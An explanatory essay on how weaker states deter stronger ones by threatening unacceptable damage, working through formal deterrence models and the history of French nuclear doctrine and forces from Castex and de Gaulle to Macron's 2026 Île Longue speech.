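# How weaker states deter stronger ones by threatening unacceptable damage

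## How a threat of damage can hold back a stronger state

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making it look worse than leaving things as they are. In international politics, a government usually does this by threatening war, or some particular harm during a war, so that another government will not attack. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War and concerns two superpowers of roughly equal strength, but deterrence does not require equality. A state that would certainly lose a war may still prevent one if it can do the winner more harm than the victory is worth. France built its nuclear doctrine on this idea and called it deterrence of the strong by the weak. Other weaker states have relied on versions of it with fewer nuclear weapons or none. In recent debates about artificial intelligence, some writers ask whether states that have fallen behind could restrain the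 leading state or company in the same way.

### Punishment, denial and compellence

The American strategist Glenn Snyder, the subject of Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, distinguished two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it likely to fail, for instance with minefields, air defences or an army large enough to hold the frontier. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening to hurt whoever commits it, even though the threatener cannot physically stop it. A missile submarine cannot keep tanks out of a capital, but it can make a government hesitate to send them by putting that government's own cities at risk.

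Punishment appeals to weak states because it costs less than denial. Denial becomes more expensive as the opponent's army grows, whereas the force needed to wreck a city depends on the city and hardly at all on that army. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) cites Steve Fetter's calculation that one 20-kiloton bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. However, a state can demonstrate its means of denial in exercises, but according to an argument in *Beyond deterrence*, it has more difficulty convincing an opponent that it is willing to punish.

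Either kind of deterrence asks the opponent only to refrain from acting. Strategists use the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent stop or undo something already under way, and they generally regard it as harder. A state trying to deter can announce its condition and wait, for years if necessary, but a state trying to compel has to set a deadline and often has to begin hurting the opponent to show that it is serious. The opponent must then back down publicly, while a government that does not attack can always say that it never intended to. The Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, points out that successful coercion is easy to observe because retreat is public, but when no attack comes, deterrence is only one possible reason.

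### The basic inequality

Suppose a strong state is considering an attack on a weak one. Call the value of the prize V and the chance of winning it p, so that the attacker expects to gain p × V. The weak state threatens damage D. It can inflict that damage only if its means of retaliation survive the attack, which has probability s, and if it then decides to use them, which has probability c. The attacker holds back when

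s × c × D > p × V

The overview *Deterrence theory* uses the same comparison but with a single probability on the left, the chance that the deterrer carries out its threat. For a weak state, splitting that probability into s and c is useful because the stronger side can lower each one separately. It lowers s by targeting the missile sites and c by frightening the cabinet.

If V is 10, D is 200 and p is 1, the attacker is sure to win but holds back if 200 × s × c is greater than 10. This means that s × c, the probability of retaliation, must be greater than 5 percent. If the weapons have an even chance of surviving, the government need only be slightly more than 10 percent likely to use them. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of damage to prize matters, which here is twenty to one. If D were 20, retaliation would have to be more than 50 percent likely, and if D were 8, even certain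 retaliation would not deter the attacker, because the damage would be less than the value of the prize.

The attacker's own arsenal is not a separate term in the inequality. It matters only if it changes another term, by destroying the defender's weapons before use, making conquest more certain, or scaring the defender out of retaliating. A state with fifty times as many warheads as the defender still loses the same cities if the defender's few warheads reach them. Denial also matters, because a defender whose army cuts the attacker's chance of success from 1 to 0.5 halves the right-hand side. Retaliation then needs to be only 2.5 percent likely to deter the attack.

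All five quantities are the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong. The inequality also assumes that the attacker's government weighs losses by their probability and neither avoids nor seeks risk. A large D does not guarantee deterrence. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) see no strong reason to think that very high costs will keep states from war, and note that Norman Angell argued in 1910, shortly before the First World War, that they would. Their objection applies to arguments that consider only D, because doubling the damage does not deter an attacker who sees no chance of suffering it.

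### Why a weak state would carry out its threat

The attacker has good reason to doubt that the weaker state will retaliate. Once the attack has succeeded, retaliation will not recover the prize, and the stronger state still has most of its weapons and may destroy the weaker one in return. Ellsberg (1968) modelled this problem as a small game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first delivered in 1959. One player decides whether to comply or resist, and the other then decides whether to accept the result or punish. Punishing also harms the punisher, so the threat is inherently somewhat implausible. An attacker who reasons this way sets c at zero, so the threatened damage multiplied by c is also zero and cannot exceed the value of the prize.

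When two superpowers have second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could still retaliate, neither can destroy the other without being destroyed itself, so nobody would believe a threat to do so deliberately. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) offered a way round this that he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can threaten to start, or to stay in, a confrontation that might get out of hand as armies mobilise, commanders disperse weapons and delegate authority, or radar operators misread a signal. This threat is easier to believe because the government accepts only a small chance of disaster. A few chances in a hundred may be enough to satisfy the inequality.

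Schelling argued mostly from theory and, as Powell notes, offered no systematic evidence that crises could escape control. Powell adds that later research on accidents and military command has supplied much of that evidence. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded from the records of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start it. They accepted some of that risk and consciously manipulated it to influence Soviet choices. Scholars disagree about whether the danger is greater in small nuclear states, because their systems of control are thinner, or lower, because they have fewer weapons to look after. Even Kenneth Waltz, who saw no reason for new nuclear states to be more accident-prone than old ones, held that the remaining risk of use is what deters. This puts a weak state in an uncomfortable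 position, because perfectly safe control over its weapons would remove part of the threat along with the accidents.

### Resolve

How much risk will a government run? Powell calls the answer its resolve, the greatest risk of catastrophe that a side will run rather than give way. Suppose it values prevailing in a crisis at w, giving way at −a, and catastrophe at −n, with catastrophe the worst of the three. If it stands firm and so runs a risk r of catastrophe, and would otherwise be sure to prevail, its expected payoff is

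w × (1 − r) − n × r

It will stand firm as long as this is at least −a. Collecting the terms in r gives w + a ≥ r × (w + n), so the largest acceptable risk is

R = (w + a) / (w + n)

Resolve therefore rises as winning becomes more valuable or giving way becomes worse, and falls as the catastrophe becomes worse. R is a ratio of one government's own values, so using it doesn't require comparing one country's suffering with another's.

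Suppose a strong state wants a province that it values at 10. It would lose 2 in prestige by backing down and 200 in a nuclear retaliation, so its resolve is 12/210, or about 6 percent. Prevailing is worth 0 to the weak state, because it would only keep what it has. It counts the end of its independence as a loss of 80 and nuclear destruction as a loss of 100, so its resolve is 80/100, or 80 percent. Even if it counted destruction as a loss of 200, its resolve would be 40 percent. The weak state's resolve is higher because giving way would already take most of what it has, leaving it much less to lose by holding on, and not because it is braver.

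This also softens the difficulty that Ellsberg described. As the cost of giving way approaches the cost of catastrophe, R approaches 1, and a threat to fight on at any risk stops looking absurd. But the strong state's resolve depends on what the weak one can do to it. If retaliation would cost the strong state 20 instead of 200, its resolve is 12/30, or 40 percent, and the gap narrows or disappears. (Missile defences, the subject of Powell's article, work on the same term.)

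In Powell's model of a crisis between two such governments, each decides how long to hold out as the risk of disaster grows, and the first to quit loses. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are risks and both sides run the risk that the loser bid, since the crisis ends when the loser quits. If everyone knows which side has the greater resolve, the less resolved side has no reason to bid, and there is no crisis. Crises arise when the balance of resolve is in doubt and each side thinks it can outlast the other. Even then, both stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, a state that would accept a 10 percent risk for a certain victory runs a risk of about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer would only improve its chance of winning, not guarantee it.

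Powell concludes that when the survival of a small nuclear state's regime is at stake, the balance of resolve will in most cases clearly favour the regime, and its nuclear weapons will strongly inhibit attempts to overthrow it, even by the United States. He explicitly assumes that both sides regard a nuclear exchange as worse than backing down, and that their actions in a crisis change the chance of an exchange. When less is at stake, he expects the balance to be less clear and the outcome harder to predict.

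### When nuclear risk weakens the defender

For those lesser questions, risk can work against the side that relies on it. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) models a dispute between two nuclear-armed states over something important to both but not vital to their survival. The defender first chooses how heavily to arm with conventional (non-nuclear) forces. The challenger then decides whether to seize the disputed asset, and if it does, the defender either gives the asset up or fights. A fight ends in a conventional victory for one side or an unintended nuclear exchange. The risk of a nuclear exchange is higher in longer wars, and wars last longest when the armies are evenly matched.

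The challenger will stay away only if war looks bad enough to it and the defender is willing to fight. A greater risk of nuclear escalation makes war worse for both sides, so it discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight.

In a simple version of Schram's model, both sides value the asset at v, lose k per unit of time while fighting, and lose M in a nuclear exchange, which breaks out at a rate ρ. If the pace of conventional fighting is set to 1, the formulas depend only on x = v / (k + ρM). The defender will fight only if its chance of winning a conventional war is at least 1 − x, and the challenger will stay away only if that chance is at least x. Deterrence requires both, so the defender's chance of winning must be at least the larger of x and 1 − x. For illustration, let v = 4, k = 5 and M = 100.

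| Rate of nuclear escalation (ρ) | Chance of winning at which the defender will fight | Chance of a defender's victory that puts the challenger off | Chance needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A small nuclear risk helps deter the challenger, so the defender can manage with weaker conventional forces. But if the risk grows past a certain point, the defender becomes reluctant to fight. The challenger also wants to avoid war, but it can see that the defender will probably give up the asset, so it goes ahead. Schram expects nuclear risk to help deterrence when both sides care a great deal about the asset, as they did about West Germany in the Cold War, and to hurt it when both care rather little, as in many Cold War disputes outside Europe.

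Every figure in the last column is at least 50 percent, which does not help a weak state. A weak state can still deter a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. If the defender values the asset at 40 while the challenger still values it at 4, then at the highest rate of escalation in the table the defender will fight whatever its chances, and a 10 percent chance of victory is enough to deter the challenger. Schram, using a different model, agrees with Powell that deterrence is easiest when the defender has a great deal at stake and the challenger has little. He also finds that nuclear risk makes war less frequent overall, partly because defenders give way more often.

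### Why small attacks still happen

A stronger state can exploit this by asking for less. If the dispute in the earlier resolve example were over a few border villages instead of the province, the strong state would value success at 4 and failure at −1, making its resolve 5/204, or about 2.5 percent. The weak state would lose 2 by giving up the villages, so its resolve would be 2/100, or 2 percent. The 80-to-6 advantage would shrink to near equality. Nobody could be sure who would give way first, which is when crises occur in Powell's model. A threat to destroy cities over a few villages is also hard to believe.

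Snyder called the general pattern the stability-instability paradox. If both sides regard all-out war as out of the question, each may feel freer to fight below that level. Powell later modeled this effect by assuming that a state raises the risk of nuclear escalation when it brings more military power to bear. The sharper that trade-off, the less likely conflict becomes at high levels of violence and the more likely at low ones. Schram doubts that restraint is the rule. If danger grows with the length of a fight, a state may do better to use overwhelming force and finish quickly. His example from South Asia is 2019, when India ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, the Indian-controlled part of a region that Pakistan also claims, and sent in 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police. When members of parliament pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, to respond, he asked them, "Should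 I go to war with India?" Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not help him respond.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May Indian forces struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that India described as militant camps. The fighting that followed included air combat, drones, missiles, shelling and strikes on air bases on both sides, and ended with a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India and keeps nuclear weapons largely to make up for that. Those weapons did not prevent missile strikes on its territory, and India's had not prevented the killings at Pahalgam. Neither army tried to conquer the other country, which is consistent with the stability-instability paradox. But this is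 only weak evidence that nuclear weapons restrained the fighting, because India said from the start that its aims were limited, and American diplomats were pressing both governments to stop.

### Five conditions for success

A weaker state's threat has to meet five conditions, which follow from the inequality and its complications. Zagare and Kilgour likewise treat the capability to hurt, the credibility of the threat and the value of the status quo separately. The strength of the threat depends on damage, survival and use multiplied together, so it can fail if one is very low, even when the other two are high.

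1. The damage exceeds the prize. If D is smaller than p × V, even certain retaliation will not deter. The stronger side's own valuation counts, and a prize that looks trivial from outside may matter enormously to the government that wants it.

2. The means of retaliation survive. Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958 that deterrence would take sustained effort and would not follow automatically from having nuclear weapons, and that the requirements were especially stringent for forces based close to the enemy. Many weaker states have nowhere else to put theirs. Vulnerable weapons may even invite a preventive attack, one meant to destroy the means of retaliation before they mature.

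3. The weaker side would carry out its threat. The stronger side must give c a value above zero, because the weaker government has so much at stake that it might choose to retaliate or because events might take the choice away from it. A defender of its own existence meets this condition far more easily than a defender of border villages.

4. The trigger is clear. What restrains an attacker is the difference that attacking makes to its chances of suffering the damage. If it expects a 6 percent chance of retaliation when it attacks and a 4 percent chance of the same damage when it does not, only 2 points count towards the 5 that the first example required. An attacker who does not know which act will bring retaliation may also cross the line by mistake, or advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response.

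5. Restraint leaves the stronger side tolerably safe. The basic inequality treats holding back as costless. Suppose instead that the stronger state expects to lose L by waiting, perhaps because a rival is growing, and that a successful attack would remove the danger. The prize is then worth V + L. With V at 10, D at 200 and victory certain, an L of 90 raises the required chance of retaliation from 5 percent to 50, and at an L of 190 or more no threat of that size will deter. The weaker state can bring this on itself, since the weapons that increase D may also be what the stronger state fears.

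## France against the Soviet Union: the doctrine and the forces behind it

French leaders adopted an official policy very close to the basic inequality. Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, defines proportional deterrence as the idea that France could deter the Soviet Union if it could do more damage than the conquest of France was worth to Moscow. Presidents defended the idea for decades while engineers built the bombers, missiles and submarines to support it. Enough of the targeting instructions have since become public to compare what France intended to destroy with what it could have destroyed.

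### From Castex to the White Paper

In a chapter of Sokolski (2004), *Getting MAD*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais traces the idea to Admiral Raoul Castex, who published an article on the atomic bomb in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. Castex expected weak nations to acquire the bomb as well as strong ones, and he thought that having fewer bombs would matter little because a single one could do so much harm. Charles de Gaulle, who then headed the provisional government and admired Castex, set up France's atomic energy commission within days of the article's publication. The article may have influenced him, but this is a guess, and the commission's work was mainly civilian at first. By December 1954, however, officials were giving the cabinet a dossier that made the same argument, that the threat of atomic destruction should be enough to deter even a much more powerful aggressor.

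Three events then persuaded many in Paris that they could not count on the United States. American forces did not rescue the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, and Washington opposed the Franco-British expedition to Suez in 1956. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite, so American cities would soon be within its reach. De Gaulle later asked whether anyone could imagine an American president condemning tens of millions of Americans to death to honour a treaty. This is Ellsberg's problem of the implausible threat, and it is worse here because the country that would suffer for retaliating is not the one under attack.

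On 2 April 1956, Pierre-Marie Gallois, an air force colonel on NATO's staff, briefed de Gaulle at the Hôtel Lapérouse in Paris on massive retaliation, NATO's plan to answer a Soviet attack with early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. De Gaulle was out of office but expected to return. Gallois's American superior, General Lauris Norstad, had suggested the briefing, and Gallois brought secret documents to it. By the end, de Gaulle had concluded that a French force need only be able to "tear an arm" off an aggressor.

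De Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. Gallois published *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* the same year. Many people regard it as the textbook of French strategy, and Fried, in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, credits Gallois with developing the theory of deterrence of the strong by the weak. Tertrais thinks Gallois's reputation is inflated. Only a few lines of the book concern an independent French bomb, while a long passage describes the British force and implies that France could copy it. The chronology supports Tertrais. Gallois called reading Castex's article an epiphany, and in 1954 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had already written that an aggressor should know he would suffer more than he could gain. The French adopted an argument that a superpower had made for its own arsenal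 and found that it worked just as well for a small one. They kept it after the Americans had moved on to "flexible response", a strategy of answering an attack in steps.

De Gaulle gave the best-known version of the doctrine at a press conference on 23 July 1964. He said France would never match the Americans or Russians in megatons, but "a man and a country can only die but once". He argued that deterrence therefore existed as soon as a country could mortally wound the aggressor, was fully resolved to do it, and had convinced the aggressor of both. The government made this settled policy in its 1972 White Paper on defence, which stated that a country with a small population needed nuclear weapons and that a medium-sized power needed fewer of them than a great one.

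Gallois and others used the phrase "the equalising power of the atom" for the idea that a larger arsenal does not protect its owner's cities. Large arsenals also bring diminishing returns, because the biggest cities are targeted first. An American analyst calculated in 1974 that 31 one-megaton warheads would cover ten Soviet cities with 21 million inhabitants, but that covering forty more cities, with another 25 million, would take 54 more. However, the equalising effect applies only to weapons that reach their targets, and a large arsenal can still destroy much of a small one before launch.

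### From equal damage to far greater damage

Gallois wrote in 1960 that, to deter an aggressor, the threatened destruction must "at least cancel the benefits" the aggressor expected. De Gaulle agreed, telling ministers that deterrence was proportional to the stake. In the inequality, this means D must be at least as large as V.

Within a few years French writers were asking for much more, and proportionate deterrence became, as Tertrais remarks, disproportionate deterrence. Raymond Aron, the political scientist who became the doctrine's sharpest French critic, had written in 1959 of risks "out of proportion with the benefits". In 1961 Gallois called nuclear damage "incommensurable" with the harm from earlier weapons, and in 1963 General André Beaufre, another leading theorist, wanted Soviet losses to be disproportionate to any possible gain. De Gaulle adopted this language in 1964, and the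 government promised in the White Paper an immediate risk out of proportion to the stake.

The inequality supports the change, because damage equal to the prize deters a confident attacker only if retaliation is certain. Gallois used the same reasoning to argue that even a small probability of massive retaliation would deter a stronger state, because the penalty was so large.

Planners still needed a figure for the damage to threaten, and nobody in Paris knew what France was worth to the Soviet leadership. They settled on "equivalence", the idea that because a war would threaten France's existence, the damage should equal the destruction of France. De Gaulle told his ministers in January 1963 that the force would make it possible "to kill as many Russians as there are French", and that this made it certain the Russians would not attack. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing used the same reasoning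 after leaving office. In 1988 President François Mitterrand applied it to land, speaking of destroying an area at least as large as France, according to an article by Tertrais reprinted in *Articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2007), a collection from CEREM, the research centre of the French military academy.

Equivalence is easy to grasp, but it is based on the population of France, which shows what the French would lose by being destroyed. It should be based on V, what Moscow would gain by conquering them. Conquest would give Moscow ports and factories and remove an enemy behind the front in Germany. That gain was probably worth much less to Soviet leaders than 47 million of their own citizens. If so, equivalence built in a generous margin for doubts about whether French forces would survive and whether France would have the will to use them. The margin depends, though,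 on Soviet leaders valuing their citizens' lives as the French assumed they did. According to a 1980 French parliamentary report, threats against the population might not deter the leadership.

### A single blow and a final warning

France planned to retaliate all at once, against cities. Lucien Poirier, a colonel who helped write the doctrine at the defence ministry, argued that a small power's threat works only if the other side knows it will take all its losses in one blow. In a drawn-out exchange of limited strikes, the side with fewer weapons and less territory would be at a disadvantage. As Gallois put it, "France has nothing to cede that would not be herself."

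The same reasoning shaped how France planned to respond to a limited nuclear attack. In 1971 and 1972 the armed forces installed 18 missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, a thinly populated area in the south-east. An enemy who wanted to disarm France would have to hit them with so many nuclear weapons that no French government could treat the attack as minor. The missiles would probably be lost, but striking them would make retaliation from elsewhere more certain. Strategists called this the theory of the "attached goat", after the animal that shepherds tie up to draw out wolves. The theory came after the decision to build the missiles, which France had intended as a stopgap until its submarines were ready.

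A conventional Soviet attack was harder to deter than a nuclear one. In 1964 de Gaulle ordered his commanders to plan immediate retaliation on Soviet soil, but in private he avoided saying that he would answer a conventional attack as he would a nuclear one. A threat to destroy Moscow because Soviet tanks had crossed a river in Bavaria was hard to believe. French planners gradually worked out a solution that relied on tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons that can strike troops near the front.

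They argued about the purpose of these weapons for more than a decade. Poirier wanted the French First Army to have them so that it could test the enemy's intentions. The Soviets would have to commit much larger forces to get past it, and France could fire a warning shot if they did. General Michel Fourquet, the chief of the defence staff, said in 1969 that the weapons should be used with the greatest possible military effect. The White Paper was a compromise, and in 1975 Giscard spoke of the weapons as a kind of artillery. From 1976 the political purpose won out. Prime Minister Raymond Barre described their use in 1977 as a "last and solemn appropriate warning, before the Apocalypse". There would be only one such warning, although planners still wanted it to do real military damage. (De Gaulle also hoped that these weapons might draw in the Americans, which concerns alliances more than the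 bargain between France and the Soviet Union.)

The final warning gives a president an option between surrendering and destroying cities, which makes the first use of nuclear weapons easier to believe. But if the enemy keeps advancing after the warning, the president faces the original choice again, with less time and with an opponent who now expects an attack on its cities and may try to strike first.

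The warning also compensates for deliberate vagueness in the doctrine. France reserves nuclear weapons for its "vital interests", and no president has said exactly what those are. The White Paper placed them on French territory and its approaches. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) notes that French policy has since accepted that events beyond the country's borders can affect them. Presidents kept the boundary vague so that an attacker could not calculate the risk and advance to just short of the line. This conflicts with the condition that the trigger should be clear, because an enemy may cross the line by mistake. The warning is meant to alert him while he can still turn back.

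### What France aimed to destroy and what it could destroy

De Gaulle stated his aims mostly in private. A directive of 16 December 1961 required forces that could reduce the Soviet Union's "economic function" by about 50 percent. That year he also expected France to be able to destroy 20 Soviet cities by 1962. In 1962 he said that France would soon be able to kill 20 million people, and he aimed to threaten between a quarter and half of the adversary's population. In 1963 he forecast that France would be able to kill 40 to 50 million people in 1971. Gallois usually spoke of about 30 cities, and Tertrais puts the original guidance at 20 to 40.

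Tertrais reconstructs the forces as follows.

| Date | Weapons | Warheads | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 36 Mirage IV bombers with one 60-kiloton bomb each | 36 | 2.2 megatons |
| 1974 | 36 bombers as before; 18 land-based missiles of 150 kilotons; 32 submarine missiles of 500 kilotons | 86 | 20.9 megatons |
| 1981 | 36 bombers as before; 18 land-based missiles and 64 submarine missiles, all of 1 megaton | 118 | 84.2 megatons |

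The bombers of the 1960s could not have met de Gaulle's aims. If about 30 had got through, they could have hit up to 30 cities with one bomb each, but one 60-kiloton bomb would not have destroyed a city the size of Moscow. In Tertrais's illustration of an early plan, six or seven bombs fall on Moscow, two or three on each other major city, and one on each of a dozen more cities. If the other major cities were Leningrad, Kiev and Odessa, which de Gaulle often named, the plan would use 24 to 28 bombs on 16 cities. For comparison, in an American calculation of 1966, destroying 100 cities would kill 22.5 percent of the Soviet population and wreck about half of its industry.

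Poirier estimated that by 1970 France could kill 14 to 18 million Soviet citizens, with a 50 percent probability of success. That was about a third of what de Gaulle had forecast for 1971 and far below France's own population of about 50 million. The force's total yield grew dramatically over the next decade, but the total in megatons exaggerates the change because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. Analysts correct for this by raising each bomb's yield, in megatons, to the power of two-thirds and adding the results. By that measure, the French force grew from about 5.5 megaton-equivalents in the mid-1960s to 31 in 1974 and 88 in 1981. The staff of Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, estimated that killing 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying 75 percent of Soviet industry would require about 400 megaton-equivalents.

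Tertrais concludes that the forces fell short of the political leaders' stated objectives until the end of the 1970s and met the equivalence standard by 1980 or 1981. By then, besides its bombers, France had 82 one-megaton warheads, close to the 85 the American analyst of 1974 thought necessary for 50 cities. Those cities held 46 million people, about a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 to 50 percent of Soviet industry. These figures are near the lowest standard McNamara ever used for "assured destruction". Tertrais cannot tell whether the French copied McNamara, reached the same judgement independently, or arrived at a similar standard by coincidence.

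Even this later success rests on favourable assumptions. Tertrais describes the 1974 calculation as more optimistic than others, and its figure of 46 million is the population of the cities, not the number who would die. It also uses every large warhead that France had. After the fifth missile submarine entered service in 1981, France could keep up to three at sea at all times, each with 16 single-warhead missiles. A surprise attack that destroyed the silos, the airfields and the submarines in port would have left France with 48 warheads, fewer than the 57 needed for 30 cities in the same calculation. With enough notice to send a fourth submarine to sea, France would have had 64, enough for 30 cities but not for 50. Before the first submarine patrol in January 1972, France depended entirely on bombers and a few new silos, all at places that the Soviets could target in advance.

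France's failure to meet its own targets matters for equivalence, but it may not for proportionality, because 14 million dead could still have been a far greater loss to the Soviet Union than France was worth to it. The shortfall did not much trouble de Gaulle. He told his defence council in 1960 that the force was a political weapon and that "technical precision is not essential". He believed that even a small French bomb would affect an adversary's intentions as soon as it existed. Poirier's even odds of success would halve the expected damage, but that would still be a lot for the Soviet Union to risk for one country.

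Money and technology influenced the doctrine as much as theory did. French weapons were inaccurate, intelligence about Soviet bases was poor and there was little material for warheads, so France could hit only cities. Defence Minister Pierre Messmer said in 1963 that targeting them was the only option that made sense with the means available. The bombers and missiles had a range of about 3,000 kilometres, enough to reach the western Soviet Union, where most of the people and industry were. De Gaulle wanted a force that could strike in any direction, *tous azimuts*, partly to deter "an abusive protector" as well as an aggressor. That would have required a missile with a range of 8,000 kilometres, which the government decided was too expensive.

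By the late 1970s planners were paying more attention to the economy and the state than to the population. Giscard wrote that his target had been 40 percent of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals, along with the disruption of the country's leadership. He gave moral reasons for refusing to set a percentage of the population to kill. Other officials worried that Soviet civil defence and missile defence might protect people in the cities. Little evidence has emerged of how far operational plans changed, and most factories and ministries are in cities anyway.

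### Would retaliation have been suicide?

McNamara attacked independent nuclear forces in a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962. He said they were likely to become obsolete and lacked credibility, and that using one against the cities of a major nuclear power would amount to suicide. In France, Aron similarly argued that a small force like the French one was vulnerable to attack and could not do enough damage to be credible. He called Gallois's theories a "logical delirium". Aron did not oppose the weapons themselves, and regarded them as insurance against an unpredictable future.

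The objection to the doctrine is that Soviet leaders might expect the French president not to fire, since firing would not save France once Soviet armies had crossed the Rhine and the warning shot had failed. At that point, the president could either accept defeat and occupation or destroy a few dozen Soviet cities and expect the Soviet Union to destroy France in return.

Gallois replied that McNamara's argument weakened the American guarantee more than the French force, because a threat to commit suicide for an ally is even less believable than a threat to do so for oneself. He thought democracies could practise nuclear deterrence only for an absolutely vital cause. This agrees with Powell's account of resolve, since de Gaulle saw defeat as close to the worst possible outcome. After 1940, he said, the existence of France would never again be self-evident. But the same history can support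 the opposite conclusion, because France surrendered in 1940, lived through four years of occupation and recovered. A president who remembered this might well judge that France could survive another occupation but not a thermonuclear war.

Others answered that the Soviet Union might not destroy France even after a French strike, because "one does not destroy the prize". De Gaulle used this argument too. An invader who wants French factories and ports has a reason to leave them standing, and if the Soviets were likely to hold back, French retaliation would be less suicidal and therefore easier to believe. But the argument treats the two governments differently. It requires Soviet leaders who have just lost Moscow and Leningrad to ignore revenge and consider only what they can still gain, yet a French president who reasoned that way would not fire on Moscow after losing the war, because France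 would gain nothing. The argument works better if France fires while its defeat is still in doubt and a strike might stop the invasion. Even then, the Soviets would have had a strong military reason to destroy any remaining French weapons. French planners did not rely on Soviet restraint and accepted that the response might be equally massive and deadly.

France also tried to make it seem less likely that a president would deliberate before retaliating. Only the president could order a nuclear strike, and until 1981 reportedly only the president held the codes. Part of de Gaulle's case for electing the president by direct popular vote was that this one person would carry the decision. The president's sole authority meant that a cabinet could not talk itself out of retaliating, but it made retaliation depend on one person's nerve. France also refused to build shelters for its population. Officials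 thought that preparing to survive a nuclear war would suggest a lack of faith in the deterrent, though shelters would also have been expensive.

Gallois went further than most and argued that massive retaliation should be automatic. He also argued, more convincingly, that even a small chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. Critics objected that retaliation would be suicidal, but a president might still have ordered it. If Soviet leaders stood to lose far more than they could gain, they had to be almost certain before attacking that the weapons would fail or the president would give in. They had little basis for such confidence, because nobody had ever faced that decision.

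Some of the strategists who developed the doctrine doubted that France could deter the Soviet Union alone. Poirier and General Guy Méry, chief of the defence staff in the later 1970s, agreed that deterrence of the strong by the weak might not work in that case. Beaufre thought the French threat was credible only as part of a wider confrontation between the Soviet Union and the Western alliance. French leaders also argued, as the British did, that a damaged Soviet Union would fall behind the United States. Tertrais points out that there was no conceivable situation in which France would have fought the Soviet Union while the rest of the alliance stayed out.

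### What is known of Soviet views

The inequality depends on what the attacker believes, and Soviet beliefs are the least documented part of the French case. Tertrais wrote in 2004 that judging the strategy's credibility would require thorough historical research into how Moscow saw French policy. Without that research, he could only compare French intentions with French capabilities. He thinks Soviet leaders probably considered France more likely than Britain to act independently, but he cites no Soviet document for this.

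More is known about Soviet attitudes to nuclear war in general. The American strategist Henry Rowen discusses them in his introduction to Sokolski's volume, drawing on John Battilega's chapter about interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War. Rowen writes that the Soviet leadership for a long time did not share the American view that enough assured damage made further preparations pointless. It kept building missiles, air defences, civil defences and a missile defence system around Moscow. It eventually concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war, but it never accepted that vulnerability was good.

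This evidence can support either side. Leaders who planned to fight and survive a nuclear war may have expected less damage from a French strike than the French government hoped. But governments don't spend heavily on defending a capital against a danger they consider negligible. In the 1970s French engineers hardened their warheads and added devices to help them get through the defences. They later planned missiles with several warheads each, so that a single submarine could carry 96 warheads. Planners judged that number enough to weaken the defences.

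The fact that the Soviet Union never attacked France is very weak evidence that French nuclear weapons deterred it. It also did not attack in the years before 1964, when France had no operational nuclear force. Nor did it attack West Germany, Italy or Belgium, which never had nuclear weapons of their own. A Soviet army would have had to fight through American, British and German forces to reach the French border, and would have risked an American nuclear response on the way. Soviet leaders may also never have wanted to conquer Western Europe. Any of these reasons could explain the peace without the French force, though that force may still have made Soviet leaders more cautious.

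### The doctrine after the Soviet Union

The terms "deterrence of the strong by the weak" and "anti-cities" deterrence disappeared from public statements with the White Paper of 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. According to the Tertrais article in CEREM's collection, the White Paper still promised "unacceptable damage" out of proportion to the stake of a conflict, a formula that had been standard since the early 1980s. It no longer gave any percentages of Soviet industry or population.

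France retired its land-based missiles in 1996, and in 2008 it cut its stock to fewer than 300 warheads, half the Cold War maximum, according to the French defence ministry's brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. The force now consists of four missile submarines, at least one of them always at sea, and aircraft that carry nuclear cruise missiles.

On 2 March 2026, in a speech at the submarine base of Île Longue in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer publish the total (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, published by the American research institute CSIS, describes this as the first increase since 1992. Macron also offered European allies a larger part in French deterrence, but kept the decision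 to use the weapons for the French president alone.

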